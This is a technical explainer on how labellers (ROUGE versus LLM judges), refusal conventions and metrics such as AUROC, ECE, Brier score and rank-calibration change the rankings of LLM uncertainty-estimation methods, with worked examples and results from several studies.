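Two baselines that just counted the tokens or characters in an answer gave the clearest evidence of a shared length bias. They were competitive with real uncertainty methods when answers were marked by word overlap or text representations, but came last when language models judged the answers. Santilli and colleagues suggest that this bias may explain why sequence probability ranked so high in the 2023 paper that introduced the LM-Polygraph software.

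The prompt probably made the problem worse by asking for "a single brief but complete sentence", when the reference answers in such datasets are often a word or two. A threshold that works for one-word answers will reject many correct sentences. The researchers found that the best threshold changed with the task and with how wordy the answers were.

ROUGE-L recall avoids the length penalty because extra words don't lower the score. But "Paris or Lyon or Marseille" would also count as a correct answer to the question about the capital of France, so a model could pass by listing guesses.

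### Replacing ROUGE with an LLM judge

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how much the reported results change when an LLM judge replaces ROUGE. The study tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three sets of factual questions: TriviaQA, SQuAD without its source passages, and NQ-Open, which comes from real Google searches. It marked the answers once using ROUGE-L F1 with a threshold of 0.3 and once using GPT-4o-mini.

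The table gives AUROC averaged over the three datasets, using prompts with no worked examples. Effective rank is an internal-state method that estimates how many directions the hidden states spread across.

| Method | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Effective rank | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| EigenScore | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
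| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

Answer length ranks first on both models under ROUGE, but semantic entropy ranks first on both under the judge. On Llama, answer length's score drops the most when the judge replaces ROUGE, followed by the scores of effective rank and EigenScore, which correlate strongly with length (0.76 and 0.83). The researchers had adapted effective rank for this purpose themselves, and they say its early results under ROUGE looked promising. On NQ-Open with Mistral, it scored 0.925 under ROUGE and 0.678 under the judge.

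The study's headline result is a 45.9% drop in perplexity's AUROC on NQ-Open with Mistral, from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage is the difference divided by the lower score. Relative to the original 0.852, the drop is about 31%, which is still large.

If the judge was right, ROUGE's mistakes must have been strongly related to the scores to produce this drop. ROUGE accepted only 7.8% of the answers in that panel, while the judge accepted 39.0%, so at most 66% of ROUGE's "wrong" labels were true and (a + b − 1) was at most 0.66. Mistakes unrelated to the scores would then have turned perplexity's 0.584 under the judge into 0.56 or less under ROUGE, but its actual result under ROUGE was 0.852.

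A better labeller should raise AUROC where ROUGE's mistakes are closer to random, and it did on TriviaQA with Llama. The AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.77 to 0.83, and that of perplexity from 0.73 to 0.79. ROUGE accepted 58.8% of answers there and the judge accepted 71.1%, a much smaller difference than on NQ-Open with Mistral.

The size of the bias also depends on the prompt. When the prompt included five examples of short answers, Llama's answers looked more like the references, and perplexity averaged 0.78 under both labellers. Mistral's answers stayed wordier, and its perplexity score still fell from 0.78 under one labeller to 0.64 under the other.

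In another test, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no information. On NQ-Open, AUROC under ROUGE rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four.

Some of these figures need caution because the study probably reports whichever direction of each score works better, as the benchmark by Li and colleagues appears to. None of the 216 AUROCs in the study's full tables is below 0.5, although a dozen are between 0.50 and 0.52. In the headline example, perplexity on Mistral had a correlation of −0.42 with answer length. A score that falls with length should do badly when long answers get "wrong" labels, so the 0.852 may belong to perplexity with its sign reversed. If so, the gap between the labellers would still be real, but it would be misleading to say that ROUGE had made perplexity, used as intended, look good.

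### Choosing a labeller to suit a method

Since the labeller affects methods differently, a researcher can improve a method's apparent rank by choosing the right one. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much there is to gain. For each of 14 methods, they recorded how often it reached the top three in question-answering tests, first with results averaged over several LLM judges and then with whichever labeller suited that method best. These are some of the results:

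| Method | Averaged over judges | Most favourable labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56% | 67% |
| Sequence score of the greedy answer | 38% | 69% |
| Answer length | 31% | 56% |
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| TokenSAR | 6% | 6% |

A model produces its greedy answer by always choosing the most likely token. The sequence score of this answer ranks in the top three in 38% of tests under the averaged judges, well behind semantic entropy, but someone promoting the score could raise this to 69% by choosing a favourable labeller. Answer length, when its promoter can also choose the labeller, does as well as semantic entropy does under the averaged judges. The results with a chosen labeller are upper limits, since few researchers would search through every labeller, but a study that picks one out of habit could choose a favourable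 one by accident.

They also compared the complete rankings from different labellers. On SQuAD and on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, the rankings from LLM judges were mostly similar to one another, as were those from most versions of ROUGE, but the two groups of rankings differed.

ROUGE-2 and BLEU gave odd scores to short answers because of how the standard software handles them. ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of words, and BLEU counts matching sequences of up to four words. The software returns zero if the answer or the reference is shorter than two words for ROUGE-2 or four words for BLEU, so ROUGE-2 gives the answer "Paris" a score of zero against the reference "Paris". Most of the references were one or two words long, so this affected a large share of the labels.

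The judges' rankings were closer to those from BLEU and ROUGE-2 than to those from other versions of ROUGE. Ielanskyi and colleagues take this as a sign that judges may be more reliable. But BLEU and ROUGE-2 mishandle short answers, so agreement with them is weak evidence of accuracy. The comparison with human annotators by Santilli and colleagues is a much better reason to prefer judges.

### What LLM judges still get wrong

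LLM judges make fewer mistakes than ROUGE on factual questions, but they still make some. *The Illusion of Progress* had three people check 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. They agreed with 74% of the judge's "wrong" labels and 40% of ROUGE's. The researchers chose the sample to focus on answers where the judge and ROUGE disagreed, so both figures should be higher for ordinary answers.

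Judges also mark the same answer differently, and one judge may change its mark when run twice. Ielanskyi and colleagues collected 14 judgements of each answer, using different models, prompts and temperatures. With a single judgement, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC reached 0.04, or roughly plus or minus 0.08 at 95% confidence. By comparison, the second- and fourth-ranked methods in the main results of Farquhar and colleagues were 0.011 apart.

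Their remedy is to calculate AUROC separately with each judge's labels and average the results. Using four judges roughly halves the standard deviation, and using more than about ten adds little. The extra labels are cheap because a judge only has to write "yes" or "no", and the whole set of experiments cost about $40.

The 0.04 figure probably overstates the risk of a reversal. A strict judge may lower the AUROC of every method without changing their order, and the figure doesn't measure how much the differences between methods vary. Averaging also can't remove a bias that all the judges share. If every judge is biased toward confident wording, for example, the average will be too.

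A badly worded prompt can create such a bias. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested judges on COLLIE, a set of writing tasks with rules that a program can check exactly, so the true labels were known. Judges are usually prompted to check whether an answer means the same as the reference, but on these tasks two texts can both follow the rules and have completely different meanings. The judges' labels mostly failed to reproduce the true ranking of the methods, and only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, came close.

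Some researchers recommend tasks with exact checks, including programming problems with automated tests, because no labeller has to judge the answers. But a ranking of methods on code can't establish their ranking on factual questions, because the best method may differ.

Evidence on the same judge can vary between studies, as it does for AlignScore. In tests by Santilli and colleagues, it was among the labellers that agreed most closely with people. In tests by Ielanskyi and colleagues, its labels consistently produced a different ranking of the methods from every other labeller's. They used the smaller version of AlignScore with default settings and say that some adjustment might have improved its agreement.

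Santilli and colleagues warn that using the same language model as the judge and in the uncertainty estimation method could inflate the method's results. If the model assigns a high probability to a false answer being true, P(True) will give that answer a low uncertainty score, and the same model may also accept it as correct when acting as the judge. The judge usually has the reference answer, which should prevent many such mistakes.

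Santilli and colleagues also expect the effect to be limited because judges make few mistakes. But when right or wrong answers are rare, even a few false labels matter a lot. In their own check, the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, came from the same family as Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote all 450 answers that people marked, so the results may not carry over fully to answers by other models.

Entailment models could cause a similar problem, because semantic entropy relies on one and AlignScore's training included entailment data. A model that treats "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers would raise semantic entropy, and it might reject a correct answer if used as a labeller. Neither study measured how often this happens.

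Trained classifiers depend most directly on the labeller because they learn from its labels. Santilli and colleagues trained one version of their classifier on labels from the LLM judge and another on labels from ROUGE-L recall. A classifier can learn to predict the labeller's systematic errors as well as which answers are correct, and both raise its score if the same labeller marks the test. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini labelled all the answers, so some of the trained classifiers' lead could come from predicting its mistakes. A test with human labels would show how much of the lead comes from this.

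The choice between two good judges may not matter much. Agnimo and colleagues replaced their Llama judge with a Qwen model on the three tasks that used a judge. On short factual questions and questions about things that do not exist, the two judges gave very similar labels, and the results for the methods barely changed. On long answers, Qwen marked fewer answers as failures, but the two judges ranked the answers' quality in much the same order, and the comparison of methods again changed little.

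This is good evidence that the low agreement between tasks in that study did not come from the quirks of one judge. It can't rule out mistakes that both judges make, and it doesn't show how the ranking would have changed under ROUGE.

### Answers that decline to answer

Labellers sometimes disagree because they chose to measure different things, and the most important example is how they label "I don't know". *The Illusion of Progress* counts such answers as hallucinations. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) count them as truthful in *CHORD*, a method for detecting hallucinations across different models. Li and colleagues exclude them. Agnimo and colleagues exclude them for short factual questions but count them as successes for questions about things that do not exist.

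The choice can matter more than any of the mistakes discussed above. With five examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions in *The Illusion of Progress*. The judge accepted 18.3% of its answers, or about 759, which leaves about 2,467 wrong ones. Suppose two methods both have an AUROC of 0.80 on the questions that the model did answer. One gives every refusal a lower uncertainty score than any other answer, and the other gives every refusal a higher one. The three conventions would then produce these AUROCs:

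| Refusals count as | Method that scores refusals lowest | Method that scores refusals highest |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| right | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| excluded | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Real methods will be less extreme, but the two patterns are plausible. If a model declines to answer every time, its samples all mean the same thing and semantic entropy is close to zero. P(True) might be high or low, because it's unclear how a model should reply when asked whether "I don't know" is true.

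A few refusals can change AUROC a lot if there are few right answers or few wrong ones. On the short factual questions, Agnimo and colleagues excluded 233 refusals by Llama-2-7B, which left 130 right answers and 1,637 wrong ones. Counting the refusals as right would have raised the number of right answers to 363, nearly two thirds of them refusals. AUROC would then have depended mainly on how each method scored refusals.

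Each of these conventions can be reasonable, depending on the system's purpose. A system meant to prevent false statements should treat a refusal as safe, but one meant to find questions that need a better answer should treat it as a failure. Reversals caused by this choice reflect that difference in purpose, while those caused by how ROUGE scores long correct answers are measurement errors.

### When length is a real signal

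Longer answers can really be worse, so a link between length and uncertainty does not always come from labelling errors. In *The Illusion of Progress*, wrong answers tended to be longer even when the LLM judge marked them. With examples in the prompt, the length of Mistral's answer had an average AUROC of 0.69 against the judge's labels, compared with 0.64 for perplexity and 0.66 for length-normalised entropy. The average length of ten samples reached 0.71, close to semantic entropy at 0.73.

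This seems to conflict with the results of Santilli and colleagues, where length ranked last when judges marked the answers. The prompts may explain the difference. Santilli and colleagues asked for one complete sentence, which leaves less room for length to vary. *The Illusion of Progress* asked for answers "as briefly as possible", so a long answer was a sign that something unusual had happened.

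RAGTruth gives better evidence because people marked its answers by hand. Agnimo and colleagues divided the answers into five equal groups by length. For Llama-2-13B, the share of answers with at least one unsupported statement rose from 27% in the shortest group to 85% in the longest. For the same model's answers, the number of tokens had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the 46 uncertainty methods.

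Much of this could follow from the rule that a single unsupported statement makes the whole answer a failure. If every sentence had an independent 10% chance of being unsupported, 27% of three-sentence answers would fail, as would 85% of 18-sentence answers. Length would then predict failure even though sentences in long answers were as reliable as those in short ones. The labels would be correct, and the AUROC of a method that followed length would accurately reflect how well it finds answers containing an error. But the method would not help a reader decide which of two equally long answers to trust.

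Agnimo and colleagues calculated AUROC separately within each of the five length groups to see how much length explained. The average AUROC of length itself fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, close to chance. Sequence probability and CCP, a method designed to ignore uncertainty about wording, still scored between 0.64 and 0.75 in every group with Mistral, so length can't account for most of their success on that model. The two methods scored near or below chance with both Llama models. AttentionScore rose from 0.50 in the shortest group to 0.77 in the longest with Llama-2-13B, but showed no such trend with Mistral.

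## How the choice of metric changes the winner

Even with perfect labels, two metrics can rank the same methods in opposite orders. Suppose a model gives ten answers, six right and four wrong, and two methods assign a confidence to each. Method A gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.97 to every wrong one. Method B gives 0.6 to all ten. Method A separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but its confidence in the wrong ones is far too high. Method B's confidence equals the share of right answers, but it can't be used to tell which answers are right.

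| Metric | Method A | Method B | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 1.00 | 0.50 | ordering answers by risk, with a cut-off to be set later |
| Expected calibration error, ECE (lower) | 0.38 | 0.00 | reading a confidence as a probability |
| Brier score (lower) | 0.38 | 0.24 | acting on probabilities when the costs of mistakes are unknown |
| Area under the precision-recall curve, AUPRC (higher) | 1.00 | 0.40 | sending the most doubtful answers to a reviewer |
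| Risk-coverage area (lower) | 0.11 | 0.40 | answering some questions and declining the rest |
| Prediction-rejection ratio, PRR (higher) | 1.00 | 0.00 | the same, compared across models of different accuracy |
| Rank-calibration error, RCE (lower) | 0.00 | 0.00 | checking that quality falls steadily as uncertainty rises |

Method A wins on four of these metrics, Method B wins on two, and they tie on the last.

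### How the metrics work

ECE sorts answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

All of Method A's answers fall in the top bin, where the mean confidence is 0.982 and the accuracy is 0.6, so its ECE is 0.382. With narrower bins that separated 0.97 from 0.99, its ECE would be 0.394.

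The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If we group answers that have the same confidence, it splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − separation + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Here the calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. Separation is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. The last term depends only on the share of answers that are right. Method A gets 0.376 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.376, and Method B gets 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Method A has the best possible separation, but its calibration error adds more to its score than its separation subtracts.

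AUPRC measures how well uncertainty scores help a reviewer find wrong answers when the reviewer checks the most uncertain answers first. Precision is the share of checked answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong answers that the reviewer has found so far. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall.

The risk-coverage area describes a system that answers only its most confident questions. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, and the area is the average risk over all levels of coverage. PRR starts from the same kind of curve, drawn for the quality of the answers that remain, and rescales the area under it:

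PRR = (area for the method − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order)

### Rescaling can fix calibration but not order

Method A is easy to repair by replacing 0.99 with 1 and 0.97 with 0, which brings its ECE and Brier score to zero and leaves its AUROC at 1. Any strictly increasing function leaves AUROC unchanged because it keeps the scores in the same order. A function that isn't strictly increasing can lower AUROC. For example, rounding Method A's scores to one decimal place turns them all into 1.0 and drops its AUROC to 0.5. No function can repair Method B, because all ten answers would still have the same score.

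Many uncertainty methods don't produce probabilities. A sequence score or a semantic entropy can be well above 1, so researchers must convert it to a confidence before computing ECE. Calibration rankings of these methods therefore depend partly on how well the conversions work.

Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, compared four methods on Llama 3.2 3B. They converted sequence scores U with

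confidence = 1 − (U − lowest U) / (98th percentile of U − lowest U)

after cutting any higher score down to the 98th percentile. They took both limits from the test answers themselves. The most certain answer therefore always gets a confidence of 1 and the least certain always gets 0, however accurate the model is. If the scores are evenly spread, the mean confidence is about 0.5, and if most of them lie near the minimum, it is close to 1.

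They used the same conversion for CoCoA, their version of CocoaMSP, which multiplies the sequence score by the disagreement between samples. These were the winners:

| Dataset | Highest AUROC | Lowest ECE |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | CoCoA, 0.687 | self-report with several samples, 0.146 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | CoCoA, 0.844 | CoCoA, 0.062 |
| TriviaQA | sequence probability and CoCoA, 0.841 | agreement between samples, 0.134 |
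| GSM8K (school maths) | sequence probability, 0.838 | CoCoA, 0.081 |

The winner changes with the metric on three of the four datasets. On GSM8K, CoCoA's ECE was only 0.023 lower than sequence probability's 0.104. A different conversion of scores to confidence values could easily reverse that order, but no increasing conversion could close the gap in AUROC, where CoCoA scored 0.786.

### Rank-calibration

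Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, proposed a metric that needs no conversion. Their principle is that answers with higher uncertainty should be worse on average. For an answer with uncertainty u, let q(u) be the average quality of all answers at that level of uncertainty. Then

RCE = average of |share of answers with expected quality of at least q(u) − share of answers with uncertainty of at most u|

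In practice, calculating the rank-calibration error (RCE) involves sorting the answers by uncertainty into equally full bins and comparing each bin's rank by uncertainty with its rank by quality. Suppose five bins, from most to least certain, have average qualities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The second and third bins are each one place off out of a possible four, a gap of 0.25. The other three have no gap, so averaging over the five bins gives an RCE of 0.10.

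Huang and colleagues proved that, when answers are labeled right or wrong, a strictly decreasing function can turn an uncertainty score into a perfectly calibrated confidence if and only if the score's RCE is zero. RCE therefore measures whether a score can be converted this way, while ECE measures whether a confidence measure is already calibrated. They also proved that, for any two values above 0 and up to 0.5, some confidence measure has the first as its RCE and the second as its ECE, so within that range neither value constrains the other.

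RCE also works with graded quality scores, so it doesn't need a threshold for counting an answer as correct. The choice of threshold strongly affects AUROC. When Huang and colleagues labelled GPT-3.5-turbo's TriviaQA answers with ROUGE-L, the sequence score performed worst at thresholds below 0.2 and best at thresholds above 0.8. Using the raw ROUGE-L score removes the threshold but still penalizes long correct answers.

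RCE ignores how much answer quality falls as uncertainty rises, which is a serious weakness. Suppose two methods each sort 500 answers into five equal bins, from most to least certain. The first method's bins are 62%, 61%, 60%, 59% and 58% correct, and the second's are 100%, 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% correct. Both methods have an RCE of zero, but their AUROCs are 0.52 and 0.88. Under RCE's definition, a method that gives every answer the same score, such as Method B, also gets zero.

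The choice of metric can change which method ranks higher. Agnimo and colleagues found that, on questions about things that do not exist, the number of tokens in the answer scored better than SentenceSAR, a sampling method that weights samples by their similarity, on both AUROC (0.70 versus 0.66) and PRR (0.41 versus 0.21). SentenceSAR scored better on RCE (0.15 versus 0.25, where lower is better).

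RCE rankings also change with the task. With Llama-2-7b-chat on NQ-Open, Huang and colleagues measured an RCE of 0.21 for the sequence score and 0.07 for semantic entropy, using ROUGE-L and the higher of two sampling temperatures. On SQuAD, the figures were 0.05 and 0.21. The order reversed under all four quality measures, so the choice of quality measure alone is unlikely to explain the reversal.

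### Twenty-four methods that need only text

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, measured AUROC, ECE and the Brier score for 24 methods that work from a model's text alone. They tested the methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. Each model answered 500 questions from each of four datasets. GPT-5.1 judged the free-text answers to TriviaQA, CoQA and HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, and a program checked the answers to the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

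One clear reversal involves two self-report prompts for GPT-5-mini on CoQA. The CoT (chain-of-thought) prompt asks the model to reason, answer and state its confidence. The VPD (verbalized probability distribution) prompt asks for several candidate answers and a "None of the above" option, with confidences that add up to 1. The model answered each question once.

| Prompt | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
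|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | 95.6% | 0.682 | 0.010 | 0.041 |
| VPD | 94.4% | 0.803 | 0.103 | 0.062 |

CoT's low ECE, about one percentage point, takes little skill to achieve at this accuracy. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.956 would have produced an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.0421, compared with CoT's 0.0413. CoT's stated confidence was therefore barely more useful than a constant. VPD separated right answers from wrong ones better but was badly calibrated, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.053 that a constant confidence would have produced on its answers.

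The difference in AUROC is less certain than the difference in ECE. CoT produced only 22 wrong answers and VPD only 28, so their AUROCs have standard errors of roughly 0.06 and 0.05.

Reversals like this were also in the minority. Wang and Zhang tested four self-report prompts on 12 free-text panels. With one answer per question, the same prompt had the highest AUROC and the lowest ECE in eight panels. Three of the four exceptions involved GPT-5-mini. VPD had the best average on both metrics across all 12 panels.

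The 11 sampling methods give a cleaner comparison because they all scored the same answers. Here are five of them, averaged over the 12 panels:

| Method | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.783 | 0.151 | 0.160 |
| DegMat | 0.782 | 0.135 | 0.157 |
| SEU | 0.765 | 0.208 | 0.210 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.761 | 0.156 | 0.167 |
| Inverse-Entropy | 0.756 | 0.120 | 0.159 |

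SelfCheckGPT measures how much the samples contradict the answer, SEU compares numerical representations of the samples, and Inverse-Entropy rewords the question and tracks how the answers change. Inverse-Entropy ranked last of the 11 methods on AUROC but first on ECE.

Kendall's tau between the AUROC and ECE rankings of the 11 methods is 0.20, so 60% of method pairs are in the same order in both rankings. Tau is 0.38 between the AUROC and Brier score rankings. Part of this disagreement comes from near-ties, since the best and worst AUROCs are only 0.027 apart.

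The rest may have more to do with rescaling than with the methods. Wang and Zhang set aside 50 questions per panel for light tuning, including the choice of an increasing function to turn uncertainty into confidence. They don't give the function's form, but the results suggest it didn't fit each panel closely. With Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, where about a quarter of the answers were right, SEU had an ECE of 0.55. Using the accuracy on the 50 tuning questions as the confidence for every answer would typically have given a calibration error of about 0.05.

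Wang and Zhang recognise the problem and rely mainly on AUROC for the sampling methods, with ECE and the Brier score as secondary evidence.

The paper concludes that no method wins everywhere. On the free-text datasets, SteerConf, which repeats the question with prompts that push the model towards caution or confidence, had the best AUROC, at 0.826. VPD averaged over several samples was effectively tied with it at 0.825 and had the best calibration, with an ECE of 0.086 compared with SteerConf's 0.162.

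SteerConf multiplies the average stated confidence, the steadiness of that confidence, and the share of prompts that gave the most common answer. None of these exceeds 1, and their product is often too low. With GPT-5-mini on CoQA, 96.4% of SteerConf's answers were right, but its ECE was 0.44, which implies an average confidence of about 52%. Its AUROC was 0.776, higher than the 0.727 for sampled VPD. An increasing function fitted to labelled answers could correct much of the underconfidence without changing SteerConf's AUROC.

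The best method on each metric also depended on the model. SteerConf had the best AUROC and sampled VPD the best calibration on the two Qwen models, but the reverse was true on DeepSeek-V3.2. On TruthfulQA, two methods built for multiple-choice questions, T3 and UF, had the highest AUROC, at 0.858 and 0.856, while sampled VPD again had the lowest ECE, at 0.060.

Drawing several samples sometimes improved one metric and worsened the other. For GPT-5-mini on CoQA, it raised the AUROC of a prompt that asks for two candidate answers from 0.761 to 0.823, but also the ECE from 0.024 to 0.169. Wang and Zhang explain convincingly that when nearly every answer is right, even a few inconsistent samples pull the confidence well below the accuracy. On average across the 12 panels, sampling improved both metrics for this prompt.

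### When accuracy affects the metric

A method with no information always has an expected AUROC of 0.5. For several other metrics, the result of an uninformative method depends on how often the model is right:

| Metric and method | 60% of answers right | 95% of answers right |
|---|---|---|
| AUPRC, no information | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Risk-coverage area, no information | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Risk-coverage area, perfect order | 0.09 | 0.001 |
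| Brier score, same calibrated confidence for all | 0.24 | 0.05 |

A useless method on the stronger model therefore has a better risk-coverage area than a perfect method on the weaker one. Huang and colleagues make the same objection to the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which uses accuracy and rejection rate in place of risk and coverage. They also apply the objection to AUROC, but this is less persuasive because high accuracy alone does not raise AUROC, though it can change when a better model makes different mistakes.

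AUPRC is easy to misread when most answers are wrong, because a score that is the same for every answer has an AUPRC equal to the error rate. In the panels that Agnimo and colleagues tested, this constant score would have an AUPRC of 0.96 for Llama-2-7B on questions about things that do not exist, but 0.57 for Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth. An AUPRC of 0.90 would be poor in the first case and very good in the second. Agnimo and colleagues calculate AUPRC as average precision, because joining the points of the curve with straight lines would give a constant score (1 + error rate)/2. With 40% of answers wrong, that is 0.70 instead of 0.40.

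Within one panel, these effects are the same for every method and can't change the ranking, but they matter when a study averages over panels. The risk-coverage areas for random and perfect order are 0.31 apart at 60% accuracy and 0.05 apart at 95%, so the harder panel can have about six times as much influence on the average. PRR avoids this by dividing by the distance between random and perfect order.

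### Methods that change the answer

Some methods choose the answer as well as scoring it, and such a method can raise its AUROC by choosing worse answers. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right and a method has an AUROC of 0.70. A second method keeps the same answers and scores, except that it replaces 20 randomly chosen right answers with obvious nonsense and gives them the lowest confidence of all. Of the 40 wrong answers, the original 20 still have lower confidence than a right answer 70% of the time, and the 20 new ones always do. AUROC therefore rises to 0.85, while accuracy falls from 80% to 60%.

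A milder version of this may have happened on TruthfulQA. T3 asks the model to write an explanation in favour of each option before it chooses. With DeepSeek-V3.2, Wang and Zhang found that T3 had an AUROC of 0.865, but the model answered only 66.0% of the questions correctly. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.703, but 78.0% of the answers it was applied to were correct. Wang and Zhang suggest that reading a case for every option may have confused the model. A system that has to answer every question would do better with the answers from the semantic entropy test, despite the lower AUROC.

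A method can also produce more accurate answers and still have a lower AUROC than another method. On GSM8K, Hobelsberger and colleagues combined five separate answers and their stated confidences, which gave 78.1% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.736. Sequence probability, applied to single answers, had a higher AUROC of 0.838, but only 69.0% of those answers were correct. The results for the combined answers leave out 32 of the 500 questions, mainly because the program could not read the model's output. Even if all 32 were wrong, accuracy would be 73%, still higher than 69%.

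The risk-coverage curve is better here than AUROC because it shows how many answers the system gives and how many of them are wrong. But the area under the curve depends on the quality of both the answers and the uncertainty scores, so it can't show which of the two made a method win. Separating them requires scoring the same answers with every method, as Wang and Zhang did for the sampling methods.

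### Where the cut-off falls

Two methods can also change places because one is better at finding the worst answers and the other is better at finding the best. Suppose two methods order eight answers from most to least confident, with R for right and W for wrong:

- Method C: W R R R R W W W
- Method D: R W R W R R W W

Method C has the higher AUROC, 0.75 to 0.69. But the answer it ranks as most confident is wrong, which greatly reduces accuracy when a system keeps very few answers.

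PRR depends on the maximum share of answers rejected. Agnimo and colleagues reject from 0% to 100% of answers, but some papers stop at 75%. Over the full range, Method D has a higher PRR than Method C, 0.40 to 0.18. If rejection stops at 75%, which leaves at least two answers, Method C has the higher PRR, 0.47 to 0.25. PRRs from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same range.

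Costs can also decide the order. Suppose sending a question to an expert costs 1 and each method uses its best possible cut-off:

| Cost of showing a wrong answer | Method C | Method D |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 (shows five answers) | 6 (shows six answers) |
| 10 | 8 (shows none) | 7 (shows one) |

Method C gives a lower loss when mistakes are mild, and Method D gives a lower loss when they are serious, so no single metric can rank the two methods correctly for users in both situations.

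### Which metric should come first

AUROC is the most defensible metric for research that compares methods with different scales. It doesn't require converting the scores, and an uninformative method gets the same result whatever the model's accuracy. It also measures how well a method orders answers, which is harder to fix than the scale of its scores. A developer with labelled answers can correct the scale later with an increasing function, but this won't correct the order. AUROC's main drawback is that it covers every possible cut-off, including many that nobody would use.

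Calibration matters more when there are no labelled answers for setting a cut-off. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 10 and a referral a penalty of 1, a system that treats the stated confidence as the probability of being correct should show an answer only when that confidence is above 0.9. With Method A, it shows all ten answers, four of them wrong, for a total penalty of 40. With Method B, it refers all ten, for a total penalty of 10. If the cut-off for Method A had been set to 0.98 using labelled data, its total penalty would have been only 4.

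Conversions like the one Hobelsberger and colleagues used also make it risky to reuse a cut-off from one task on another. When they accepted only answers with a CoCoA confidence above 0.8, they kept 33% of the answers on BoolQ and 72% on SQuAD. Of the answers they kept, 91% were right on BoolQ and 96% on SQuAD.

Calibration also matters when people read the number directly, although it may or may not help them make better decisions. As Method B shows, a low ECE doesn't establish that a method finds errors. A study of 80 models also found that calibration and the ability to rank errors often diverge.

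When the costs of errors are known, expected cost is the best metric because it measures what the user cares about. Benchmark designers rarely know them, and a ranking based on one set of costs may be wrong for another user. The Brier score is a compromise because it averages over a range of costs. Suppose showing a wrong answer costs t, withholding a right one costs 1 − t, and the system shows answers whose confidence is above t. If t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a wrong answer with confidence c has an average cost of c²/2 and a right one has an average cost of (1 − c)²/2. The average cost over all answers is therefore half the Brier score.

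This gives the Brier score a practical meaning, but it also shows that the score weights every value of t equally. A hospital that considers a wrong answer 99 times as bad as an unnecessary referral has a t of 0.99, so it needs a method that works well near that value.

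## Why the best method depends on the task

A language model's answers to a question can vary because the model lacks the fact, because several answers are right, or because the question is unclear. Most uncertainty methods measure the variation without identifying its cause. The mix of these causes differs between tasks, so a method that works on one task can fail on another even when every correctness label is accurate.

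### Three reasons why answers vary

Suppose a model has to name one component of the fire triangle. It answers "fuel" with probability 0.36, "heat" with 0.35 and "oxygen" with 0.29, all of which are right. When asked who directed an obscure film, it gives the same three probabilities to three names, at most one of which is right. When asked who won "the final", with no competition named, it assumes one competition and gives one name a probability of 0.90 and another 0.10.

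| Question | Sequence score | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Fire triangle (three right answers) | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| Film director (one right answer) | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| "The final" (unclear question) | 0.11 | 0.33 |

The first two questions get identical scores, although the model can't fail the first and will probably fail the second. The third question, where the user may have meant a different competition, gets the lowest scores.

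Self-report methods use more information, because their prompt contains both the question and the proposed answer. A model may rate "fuel" as correct even though it was almost as likely to write "heat". It could also give "fuel" a lower rating because it treats the question as having a single answer, and it may not flag "the final" as unclear after answering as if it were clear. A classifier trained on internal states could learn to distinguish the three cases, but only if its training data included them.

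### The same questions written three ways

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested the three causes on closely matched questions. They started from MAQA, a dataset whose questions come with lists of right answers, and used GPT-5 to write three versions of each:

- The single-answer version adds details until only one answer from the list fits.
- The multi-answer version asks for any one item, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."
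- The unclear version removes a key detail from the single-answer one. For example, a question about the first club to win three named football cups becomes a question about "all three of those tournaments".

People checked every question and had to edit 218 of the 592 unclear ones. The final set had 539 triplets, or 1,617 questions.

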